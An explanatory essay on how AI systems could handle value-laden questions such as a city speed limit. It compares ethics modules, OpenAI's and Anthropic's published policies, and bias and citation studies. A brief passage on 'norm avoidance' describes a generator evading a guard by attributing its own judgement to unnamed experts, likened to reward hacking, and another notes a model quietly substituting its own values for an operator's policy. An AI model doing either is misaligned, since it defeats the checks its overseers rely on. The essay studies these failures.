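The model was tested only as a classifier, never inside a retrieval system. On a large benchmark that asks about one concept at a time, it answered 91.2% of the ordinary test questions correctly and 79.5% of the hard ones. On a second set, built for the study, each scenario needs all five labels. There the model scored 44.5% on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong labels, compared with 38.1% for the same base model without the added reasoning module. The second set includes only scenarios on which at least 90% of annotators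 agreed, and highly political ones were removed, so a dispute about speed limits would probably have been excluded on both grounds.

This kind of filter also can't settle the resident's question. It can block morally unacceptable answers, but "The city should lower its limit" and "The city should keep its limit" could both pass, and the filter can't supply the value of *v* needed to decide between them.

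*AI Ethics by Design* (Šekrst, McHugh and Rodriguez Cefalù, 2024) describes a prototype in which the user or company writes the directives, and the system checks both the user's input and the model's output against them. The authors call this an ethical form of RAG, with the directives as the knowledge base. Two of them work for Preamble, a company that sells such guardrails. They expect contradictions within one user's ethical values to be rare in practice. That may be true of a person, but a council's policies can easily clash, like the ones on road deaths and home care visits.

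### A moral module, a decision-maker and a guard

Jahn and colleagues' GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt) divides an agent into three parts that run in order:

permitted types of action = moral module(observation)

proposed action = decision module(permitted types, observation)

final action = guard(proposed action, permitted types, observation)

The moral module applies written rules of the form "this kind of fact is a reason for that kind of action", with priorities for when they conflict. The decision module, which can be any AI system, chooses the most useful action among the permitted types. The guard blocks the action if it isn't one of the permitted types. A moral advisor outside the system, such as a supervisor or an expert committee, corrects the system's mistakes and gives reasons.

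Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI therapist that starts with two rules: protect private data, and follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The moral module classifies the patient's location as private, so only the rule about private data applies. The decision module can't call for help without revealing the location, so it does nothing, and the guard allows this because no private data is revealed.

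The advisor then objects that the system should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds this as a rule and ranks it above the private data rule, because the private data rule applied in the criticised case.

Next, a patient sends the same message and asks the therapist not to intervene. The new rule overrides the protection of private data, but nobody has ranked it against following the patient's wishes. The moral module therefore permits either reporting the danger or not intervening, and the decision module chooses between them based on its therapeutic goal and its estimate of the risk.

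In that last case, the part of the system meant to handle only usefulness ends up making a difficult moral choice. The record would at least show two permitted actions with no ranking between them. For a question like the resident's, it would be better for the system to stop there and report that the stated values don't settle the matter, as Rao and colleagues recommend.

Jahn and colleagues report no experimental results for GRACE. They mention two proof-of-concept programs and plan to measure how much the design reduces usefulness, how reliably it follows its norms, and how well it learns from human advisors.

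The closest test comes from a master's thesis that used an earlier form of the idea. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, trained a simulated agent to deliver packages across a narrow bridge, where people could fall into the water and drown. The agent began without the relevant moral rules. It learned from a "moral judge" to treat a person in the water as a reason for a rescue, and it learned which duty comes first when two conflict. In the simulations, the agent learned its duties and acted on them.

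The judge was a program that followed fixed rules. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can recover a consistent set of rules from corrections, but not what it would learn from councillors who contradict each other. Dargasz also discusses how the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. This matters for the speed limit because the answer depends on how many deaths the change would prevent and how many hours people would lose, not just on which duties apply.

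Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), describes an agent with advisors that argue on behalf of different stakeholders about whether a norm applies in the current situation. People often have to write such norms by hand, and finding all the exceptions is even harder, so Alcaraz adds an algorithm that extracts the reasons for exceptions from data. His tests include simulated taxi driving.

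### Several moral views that vote

A system could also represent several moral views and let them choose an answer together. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose an "automated moral parliament" whose delegates stand for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate writes an answer, and the others edit it in turn to suit their own theories. Every delegate then scores each edited answer *A* from 0 to 1. The total is

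S(*A*) = w₁s₁(*A*) + w₂s₂(*A*) + w₃s₃(*A*)

where *s* is a delegate's score and *w* is the designer's confidence in that delegate's theory. The answer with the highest total wins.

The weights can decide the outcome even when the facts and the delegates' opinions stay the same. Suppose one delegate scores lowering the speed limit at 0.9 and keeping it at 0.2, while another scores lowering it at 0.4 and keeping it at 0.8. With equal weights, lowering wins by 0.65 to 0.50. If the first delegate's weight falls to 0.3 and the second's rises to 0.7, keeping the limit wins by 0.62 to 0.55.

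Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers with hand-picked scores for each theory, then asked for scores on 20 new ones. Total squared error was 35% to 72% lower than for the same models without the parliament. But without the parliament, the models saw no examples and had to give one number for all three theories. For an answer that opposed taking prisoners' organs without consent, the hand-picked scores were 0.9 for deontology, 0 for utilitarianism and 0.7 for virtue ethics, and no single number is close to all three. The 0 is doubtful, since many utilitarians would also oppose the practice. According to the post, a moral parliament's choices can also go in a circle. For example, it might prefer a lower limit to new crossings, new crossings to the current limit, and the current limit to a lower one.

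The choice of personas can also affect the outcome of a debate. In *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025), two panels of six AI personas debated a medical dilemma with the same facts. Four personas sat on both panels, joined by a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist on one and by a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser on the other. Replacing the first pair with the second drew attention to legal risk, public trust and moral injury, and all four continuing personas ended with different positions. Each panel debated only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance, since models vary from run to run. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), in which models deliberated about everyday dilemmas from Reddit, found that the rules of the exchange also affect the verdict.

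### What retrieval would require

These designs differ in what goes in, what comes out and who controls the values:

| Design | Input | Output | Who supplies the values | Built for retrieval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt (Rao and colleagues) | Task, policy and question | An answer, or "no resolution" | Operator or user | No |
| EALM (Yu and colleagues) | Retrieved or generated text | Acceptable or not, for five moral concepts | Annotators working from fixed definitions | Yes |
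| Custom guardrails (Šekrst and colleagues) | User's input and model's output | A check against written directives | User or company | As a layer around any language model |
| GRACE (Jahn and colleagues) | Observations | A permitted action | Moral advisor | No |
| Reason-based agent (Dargasz) | A simulated scene | A permitted action | Moral judge | No |
| Moral parliament (Ouwerx and colleagues) | A question | The highest-scoring answer | Whoever picks the theories and weights | No |
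| Debate panel (Zohny) | A dilemma and its facts | A debate and final positions | Whoever picks the panel | No |

Putting the policy in the prompt requires the least adaptation, because the retrieved passages can go into the same prompt. The policy's norms could come from a norm store. *IREA* (2026), which retrieves moral rules of thumb for a described situation, reports that better retrieval also improved models' ethical judgements.

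GRACE's rules apply to facts such as "the patient expressed a wish", so a retrieval-augmented system would need a component to extract comparable facts from passages of text. GRACE's types of action would become types of answer, such as reporting a fact, describing a disagreement or giving a recommendation. The moral module could then permit a recommendation only if the answer states the value it depends on, and the guard could reject a draft that omits that value.

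### The speed-limit question, step by step

A builder could combine parts of these designs into one pipeline. The following is an illustration, not a description of an existing system, and the figures are the same invented ones as before: lowering the limit would prevent 2 deaths and cost 400,000 hours a year. The pipeline keeps a record of each step:

| Step | Result | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
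| Split the question | What are the effects on deaths and travel time, and how many hours is a prevented death worth? | A judgement that these are the considerations that count |
| Retrieve the effects | 2 fewer deaths and 400,000 more hours a year | Crash studies and traffic estimates, with citations |
| State the value premise | *v* = 400,000 hours | The ministry's official rates, which the operator chose |
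| Derive a recommendation | 2 × 400,000 is more than 400,000, so lower the limit | Arithmetic |
| Write the answer | "If a prevented death is worth 400,000 hours, the city should lower the limit" | The four steps above |

A language model can draft most of this, but ordinary code should do the arithmetic. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) divides moral reasoning in a similar way. One of its prompts has a model list only the consequences of each possible action. Another gives the model a moral value and has it derive a rule for the situation step by step, or reply that the value is irrelevant.

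Now suppose that only the value premise changes:

| *v* in hours | Worth of 2 prevented deaths | Hours lost | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | Keep the limit |
| 160,000 | 320,000 | 400,000 | Keep the limit |
| 300,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 | Lower the limit |
| 400,000 | 800,000 | 400,000 | Lower the limit |

The recommendation flips at 200,000 hours, although every crash study and traffic estimate stays the same.

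Readers can also use the record to see who would benefit from better evidence. Suppose studies estimate that the change would prevent between 1 and 3 deaths a year. The threshold for *v*, which is 400,000 divided by that number, would then be between about 133,000 and 400,000 hours. A resident who puts *v* at 100,000 would keep the current limit anywhere in this range, so another crash study with a result in the range won't change her mind. For a resident who puts *v* at 300,000, the answer depends on whether the change would prevent more than about 1.3 deaths a year, so a better study could settle the matter.

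A builder can use the same swap as a test. If lowering *v* reduces the retrieved number of deaths, the value premise is affecting the factual search. If the recommendation doesn't change when *v* crosses the threshold, the generator isn't using the premise. *CORDA* (2026) makes a related comparison, running ten models on moral dilemmas with and without an explicit order of moral priorities.

### Do facts and values separate cleanly enough?

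The pipeline depends on separating facts from values, but thick terms such as "cruel" and "safe" combine the two. GRACE has this problem before any rule applies, because its moral module must first classify whether a location is "privacy-sensitive" and whether a risk is "foreseeable", and reasonable people could disagree about either.

Even a plain number can depend on a value judgement. The total of 400,000 hours gives everybody's time equal weight. Suppose 50,000 of those hours belong to home carers, who lose pay when journeys take longer, and the council gives their hours triple weight. The total becomes 350,000 + 150,000 = 500,000, and the threshold for *v* rises from 200,000 to 250,000. A resident who puts *v* at 220,000 would then favour keeping the limit instead of lowering it.

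The separation can be useful even when it isn't clean. Because the pipeline showed the total, the carers could find this problem and can propose a specific correction. A verdict with no visible steps would have hidden the same assumption. But the example does show that the pipeline can't run in only one direction, because the value premise can determine which facts the system needs. Once the council decides that carers' time counts for more, the retriever has to run again to find how many of the hours are theirs.

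### Does the component only move the choice of values?

Somebody still has to choose the policy, the advisor, the panel or the weights. In Zohny's debates, the choice of panel changed the final positions, and in GRACE the moral advisor always has the final say. A separate component could make things worse by making one official's opinion look like a neutral calculation.

The first part of this objection is correct, and none of these designs avoids it. But like a norm store, they let people inspect the choice. If a council writes down *v* = 400,000, people can question that figure at a public meeting, whereas a tendency in a model's parameters is harder to question. People lose this benefit if the operator keeps the policy secret or the answer omits it. The benefit also shrinks if the model quietly falls back on its own values, as ChatGPT did with Monica, so the builder has to test whether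 the system follows the written policy.

A conditional recommendation partly answers the objection. If the answer shows both the threshold of 200,000 hours and the ministry's 400,000, the resident can apply her own value instead.

### What happens to errors?

Each component can make a mistake and pass it on. If a pipeline has four independent steps that are each right 95% of the time, all four are right only 81% of the time. At 90% per step, the figure falls to 66%. In the AI therapist, a missing rule in the moral module led the whole system to ignore a patient in danger, even though every component followed its instructions.

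Components can also satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score without doing what its designer wanted. In a retrieval system, a generator forbidden to state its own value judgements might write "experts consider the delay acceptable." If the guard checked only for explicit recommendations, it would pass this sentence.

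Errors can also compound within a single model, because it too has to find the right effects, weigh them and draw a conclusion. It can go wrong at any of these steps without leaving a trace, whereas in a pipeline people can find the faulty step. When GRACE's advisor reports a mistake, the moral module checks whether the correct type of action was on the list of permitted types. If it wasn't, the rules need revision, and if it was, the decision module and the guard failed. Keeping the pipeline short and using code where possible also leaves fewer places for errors to occur.

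### Could a single model reason better?

A capable model can notice considerations that nobody wrote into a rule, and splitting its work between components may take away context it needs. GPT-4's near-perfect score in Rao and colleagues' experiment supports part of this objection to a separate component, because it applied the policies well without a symbolic module or a guard.

Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tested whether more structure helps. They gave 12 open models two-way moral choices from four datasets, with different instructions. Compared with answering immediately, accuracy rose by these amounts:

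| Instruction | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reason freely, then answer | 3.6 |
| Reason from a named set of values and care ethics, a theory centred on empathy and relationships | 3.7 |
| Reason from first principles | 7.3 |

Giving the model explicit values helped barely more than asking it to think first. The most helpful instruction was to derive a conclusion from basic premises, with no moral theory supplied. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Chakraborty and colleagues chose the best of 32 combinations of values and theory, and the best of six reasoning strategies, by testing them on two of the models and the same four datasets. They also found that a small model improved when trained on the reasoning of larger ones, so a single model can learn to provide some of the benefit of structure.

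All of this took place within single models, so it doesn't show whether a separate component would do better or worse. Also, accuracy here means agreement with the datasets' labels, and a model could match those labels perfectly and still have no basis for choosing between 100,000 and 300,000 hours.

Other evidence partly supports using a separate component. Jahn and colleagues cite a system that combined Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements, with explicit symbolic reasoning. The combined system was more consistent and handled deliberately misleading scenarios better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained language models to argue about dilemmas from assigned moral frameworks and to reward their own arguments, which made them decisive but easily swayed. Such a model might give the resident a firm answer and then drop it when she pushed back.

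No published test from 2026 or earlier seems to compare a modular system with a strong single model on the same judgement questions, using the same documents. A useful test would measure which answers people prefer, but it would also change *v* to check whether each system's recommendation changes accordingly, and ask readers to identify the value judgement in each answer.

A builder can separate the steps and still use the strongest available model for each step that needs one, so the choice is also less stark than the objection suggests. Separation requires only that the model receive the value premise as a written input and return its result for each step. Asking a single model to explain its answer afterwards isn't a good substitute, because the model could give a reason that didn't produce the answer, just as the citation experiments showed that a model can name a source its answer didn't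 come from. In the pipeline, the resident can change *v* from 400,000 to 100,000 and see whether the recommendation depends on it.

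## What the system should say when a question turns on values

A pipeline can keep *v*, the number of hours of travel that one prevented death is worth, as a separate input, but it still has to write the resident a reply. The wording determines whether she can see that somebody made a judgement, and whose it was. Here are five replies to "Should our city lower its speed limit?", all based on the same invented figures as before:

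| Form | Reply |
|---|---|
| Decline | "I can't advise on that. The council's transport committee sets speed limits, and you can write to it before it votes." |
| Give only the facts | "A lower limit would prevent about 2 deaths a year and add about 400,000 hours to journeys." |
| Report who holds which view | "In a survey, 70% of residents favoured a lower limit, mostly for safety. The 30% against included home carers, who lose pay when journeys take longer." |
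| Give a conditional answer | "If you think preventing a death is worth more than 200,000 hours of travel, you should support a lower limit. If you think it is worth less, you should oppose it. The ministry's rates put it at 400,000." |
| State a view with reasons | "The city should lower the limit. Two lives a year matter more than 40 seconds a day for each of 100,000 travellers. Someone who gives more weight to carers' lost pay could reasonably disagree." |

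The best choice depends on who runs the system and what the resident wants to do with the answer.

### Official services and company assistants

Declining makes most sense for a service that represents an institution. If the council's chatbot told residents that the limit should come down, they would reasonably take this as the council's position, perhaps before the councillors had voted. The same applies to a national service such as Britain's GOV.UK Chat, which answers from guidance on the government's website. Someone who asks it how to appeal against a parking fine needs the procedure, not the government's opinion on whether the fine is fair.

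A service that won't make recommendations can still do more than refuse. In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether to buy a company's stock. OpenAI rejects a reply that says only that the model isn't a licensed adviser and that the choice depends on the user's goals. In the preferred reply, the model also declines to give direct advice but offers to look up analysts' reports and set out the case for and against. The council's chatbot could similarly decline to recommend a limit, then give the crash figures and explain how the committee will decide.

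Giving only the facts works well when the reader already has a standard to apply. A traffic engineer who must follow the ministry's rates needs the figures for deaths and hours, and a discussion of their relative worth would be a distraction. An employee who asks a company assistant what the travel policy allows also needs only the facts. If she asks whether the policy is fair, the assistant can tell her who has the power to change it.

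However, facts alone don't make a reply neutral, because someone has to choose which ones to include. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* made this objection to an earlier edition of the *Model Spec*, calling it naive or disingenuous to imply that "important context" can be separated from controversy. Home carers could complain that the facts-only reply in the table leaves out their lost pay. A facts-only reply therefore suits questions where people largely agree on which facts matter.

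### Voting guides

A voting guide can report each party's position without taking sides, because what a party proposes is a matter of fact. The German tool wahl.chat, launched for the 2025 federal election, lets voters ask questions about the parties' programmes and shows the passages each answer is based on. The resident could use such a tool to find out which parties would lower the speed limit.

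Recommending a party is much riskier. Before the October 2025 general election, the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots by giving them voters' positions and asking for voting advice. In more than half of cases, the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. They rarely recommended some of the other parties, even when the positions matched those parties' own. The authority warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice, partly because nobody could check how the chatbots reached their recommendations.

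Conventional online voting guides also suggest parties, but voters can check how they do it. Voters say whether they agree with a list of statements and can often mark some as more important, and the software counts the matches. Suppose a voter agrees with Party A about the speed limit and with Party B about bus fares and parking. If all three issues count equally, Party B wins by 2 to 1. If the speed limit counts triple, Party A wins by 3 to 2.

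A voting guide gives a conditional answer. It names the party that agrees with the voter most, given a set of positions and weights. A language model could explain the statements and retrieve each party's position, while ordinary code calculated the agreement. The guide's makers would still influence the result by choosing the statements, but everyone would get the same statements and could object to them.

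### Conditional answers in a general assistant

General assistants get questions from people with very different values and usually don't know a particular user's values. A conditional reply lets users apply their own. The *Model Spec* gives a sample conditional reply to someone who asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The reply describes the advantages of each, then suggests adoption if the user mainly wants to give a dog a home, and a breeder if the user has specific needs, such as a hypoallergenic breed.

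When the user has already mentioned a priority, the assistant can use it. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the edition of the *Model Spec* that OpenAI published on 29 October 2026 gives the example of a user comparing job offers who has said earlier that they want predictable hours. The model may rely on that remark, provided it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. Similarly, if the resident had said earlier that she looks after her father and depends on carers arriving on time, the assistant could give that more weight and tell her it had done so.

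The speed limit example also shows weaknesses in conditional answers. Few people know how many hours of extra travel time they would accept to prevent a death, so the threshold of 200,000 may mean nothing to the resident. The reply could add that the delay is about 40 seconds a day for each of 100,000 people, but that makes it seem trivial, while "400,000 hours" makes it seem enormous. Giving both figures is probably fairest. A single threshold also leaves out people who refuse to trade lives against travel time at all.

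The resident's answer to the "if" also settles less than it would in the dog example. She can work out what to support from her own values, but not what the city should do, because the council has to decide for her neighbours too. A conditional reply can make this clear by addressing her own choice, as the reply in the table does with "you should support".

### When a stated view helps

A system that states a view and its reasons can bring together deaths, delay and carers' pay and show how someone might weigh them, whereas the conditional reply rests on one number. If the resident disagrees, she can find the step she disputes, which could help her prepare for a council meeting. Stating a view is also more candid, because a model that leans towards one side may influence her less openly if it expresses that leaning only through its choice of facts.

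This form suits an organisation that openly takes a side. A road safety charity's assistant can argue for lower speed limits, and visitors will discount its advice if they know who runs it, but they may not always know. In the October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI lets developers instruct a model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and concedes that the user may not realise they have done so. An assistant on a motoring club's website should say when a position is the club's, even if the underlying technology doesn't require it to.

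A general assistant has less reason to volunteer a view on a question that divides reasonable people. In OpenAI's sample reply to a user who insists that the model pick a side in a debate, the model flips an imaginary coin and answers "YES". This satisfies the request without implying that the model weighed the arguments, but it is useless to anyone who wanted reasons. If the resident explicitly asked for the best-supported recommendation, the system would help her more by giving a view and stating the value premise behind it than by flipping a coin.

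### Should such systems answer ethical questions at all?

Some people would have every system decline, including general assistants. They can argue that whoever gives ethical advice should be answerable for it. A councillor who votes for a lower limit may lose her seat, but a language model faces no such consequence. Unlike a friend advising one resident, a widely used model could also push thousands of residents in the same direction without anyone noticing. And someone who can get a verdict on demand may never work out the reasons for it, a loss Alison Hills described in her account of moral testimony. The rabbis who objected that Dicta's tool presumed to decide questions of Jewish law had a related concern.

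These arguments count heavily against issuing verdicts, but much less against helping people reach their own. They give no reason to withhold the crash figures, the survey or the arguments on each side. The 200,000-hour threshold requires the resident to do some of the reasoning herself. The operator that chose the sources and any value premise can answer for them if it has published those choices.

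A ban would also be hard to apply. An assistant that refused the 44% of conversations that Huang and colleagues' model classed as subjective would be close to useless. If it refused only questions that contain "should", it would still answer value-laden questions like "Is Mill Road safe?"

OpenAI's *Model Spec* goes further and holds that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is itself an agenda, because it implicitly endorses the status quo. That seems too strong for a council chatbot that provides the evidence and explains how to influence the vote, but more persuasive for a general assistant that won't even explain why people disagree. Refusing every ethical question would also mean refusing to say that slavery is wrong, which hardly anyone would want.

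### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2025 *Model Spec* distinguishes questions of fact, matters of taste and moral questions. For a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, OpenAI wants the model to present laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, generally without taking a stance. But the model should clearly say that fundamental human rights violations, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong. OpenAI also wants plain answers where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. For example, the model should simply say yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

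OpenAI's sample reply on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy is the closest match to the resident's question. It gives arguments on each side, about public revenue, fairness, investment and tax havens, then describes the decision as a balance between revenue, economic impact and values. A similar reply about the speed limit would list lives saved and hours lost, and add that people weigh them differently. The resident would learn what the dispute is about, but not that her answer changes at 200,000 hours per death. OpenAI's policy allows the more informative conditional reply, as the dog example shows, but doesn't require it.

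OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company writes such rules instead of leaving the matter to a more capable model. OpenAI argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in a field like mathematics, where success is objective, but doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values. The company treats objectivity as a default that developers and users can override, but only by explicit instruction, so that the change stays visible. It has also committed never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

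The October 2026 edition keeps this approach. According to Infobae, a user can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that preference from what it thinks the user wants to hear. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI also acknowledged its models don't yet fully follow the new text. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but objected that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. A developer would want guidance on cases such as a speed limit that saves lives but disadvantages carers.

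Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out similar aims for political topics. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and represent several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus". If asked, Claude should be able to make the best case for most viewpoints in terms their supporters would recognise. To pursue these aims, Anthropic rewards suitable character traits in training and, on its own platforms, gives Claude instructions before each conversation. It also uses a constitution at several stages of training, which it publishes partly so that people can tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended. Developers who build on Claude don't have to follow the even-handedness standards, so a council can't assume that a product it buys follows them.

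Both companies use agreement to decide when a model may take a moral stance. This is sensible for a service with millions of users, but someone has to judge where agreement ends. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions* (2025) observed that the *Model Spec* of February 2025 was "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral", citing its rules on extremism, hate and self-harm. Even someone who defends all those rules could accept that description.

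The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argues that Anthropic is adapting Claude to current political demands in the United States, citing a trait about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions." Anthropic says it has used this trait, along with several others, since early 2024, which weakens the charge of a sudden change. Still, the trait shows that training for neutrality involves deciding which viewpoints need more protection.

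### Testing for even-handedness

Anthropic tested six models with pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposing political sides, such as asking for an essay in favour of each US party's healthcare policy. There were 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared the two replies in each pair and judged whether they were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded how often replies acknowledged opposing views and how often the models refused:

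| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

(Anthropic's text gives no figures where the table has a dash.)

The first two columns measure different things. If the resident asks for an argument for a lower limit and her neighbour asks for one against it, a model can give each of them a forceful page that never mentions the other side and still score well on even-handedness, because it has treated them equally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its replies. Many of the prompts asked for persuasive writing, where the user wants a one-sided reply, so the 35% isn't a failure rate. But a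 builder of a retrieval system can't infer from the 94% that a resident who asks an open question will get a balanced answer.

Anthropic graded its own models, which is a reason for suspicion, but it ranked two competitors above them and published the test. GPT-5 graded a sample of the same replies and agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, though the two models could share a bias. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The setup may also have favoured some models, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their usual instructions while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. The prompts were mostly about US politics and allowed one reply each, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

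*Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*, which OpenAI had published a month earlier, in October 2025, describes a test that used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from neutral to heavily slanted. The test looked for five faults, including presenting a political opinion as the model's own and covering only one side when the user hadn't asked for that. Those two are directly relevant to the resident's question. OpenAI reported that its models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Checking single replies for a missing side complements Anthropic's comparison of pairs, and a builder could run both checks on the resident's system with its actual corpus attached.

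### What a citation shows about a value claim

A citation for "The city's streets had 31 serious crashes last year" lets the resident check whether the claim is true. If the claim is "Preventing a death is worth 400,000 hours of travel," she can confirm from the ministry's rates that the ministry uses that figure, but not that the figure is right. For a value claim, a citation can show that someone holds the view, what reasons they give, and perhaps what authority they have to act on it.

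The system should name whoever holds the view. "The ministry values a prevented death at 400,000 hours of travel" is a factual claim that the citation fully supports. Opinions from the corpus need the same treatment. If the system writes "Slower traffic isn't worth the delay" and links to a newspaper column, it presents the columnist's opinion as an established finding. It should instead write "The columnist thinks slower traffic isn't worth the delay". A faithfulness check that compares claims with passages could pass both versions, so a builder would need a separate check for missing attribution.

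For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, partly on whether they distinguished opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, were the most common, and were serious in 31% of answers. The 45% covers every kind of significant problem, so the rate at which assistants presented opinions as facts is lower. But weak attribution makes it easier for opinion to pass as fact, because readers who don't know who made a claim can't tell whether it is only somebody's opinion.

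Readers may also take the presence of sources as a sign of quality. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied this with 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly. Each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. The screenshots showed source icons, a confidence rating, both or neither.

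The indicators had small effects. Source icons and simple "high" or "low" confidence labels led to slightly more trust than percentages did, but the ratings often didn't differ from those for answers with no indicator. Showing high confidence raised an answer's perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Being correct also raised it from 3.62 to 3.77 among the same participants.

When the researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct, the indicators no longer affected trust, which depended mainly on correctness. This suggests that nothing would correct the trust source icons create on value questions, since nobody can reveal to the resident that *v* is really 300,000. The experiment covered plants, physics and medicine but included no value questions, so someone should test this inference directly.

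Confidence ratings would also be easy to misread. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance of being correct, others thought 85% of the answer was accurate, and one believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked. Next to "The city should lower its limit", the number would be even harder to interpret, because it might refer to the crash estimates, the share of sources in favour, or the model's certainty about a moral claim. A system should attach any confidence rating to the prediction of 2 deaths and leave it off the recommendation.

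### How answers shape the next question

The form of an answer also affects what people look for afterwards. In an early experiment, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao had people research disputed topics with either ordinary web search or a conversational search tool based on a language model. People who used the conversational tool asked more questions that favoured the view they already held. A model set to agree with users increased this bias, and one set to disagree did little to reduce it. The experiment used 2023 models, but the mechanism doesn't depend much on the model's capability. A single written reply can follow the slant of the question without showing people the headlines they didn't ask for but would see in a list of links.

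Suppose the resident asks, "Why are lower speed limits a bad idea?" She might want the case against them, or she might want to know whether that case is sound. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. Here the premise is a value judgement, so the model can't correct it as it would a wrong crash figure. It can give the arguments she asked for, including the 400,000 hours and the carers' lost pay, and attribute the conclusion to the people who draw it. If it added one sentence saying that supporters of a lower limit expect it to prevent 2 deaths a year, she would have a reason to ask about the other side.
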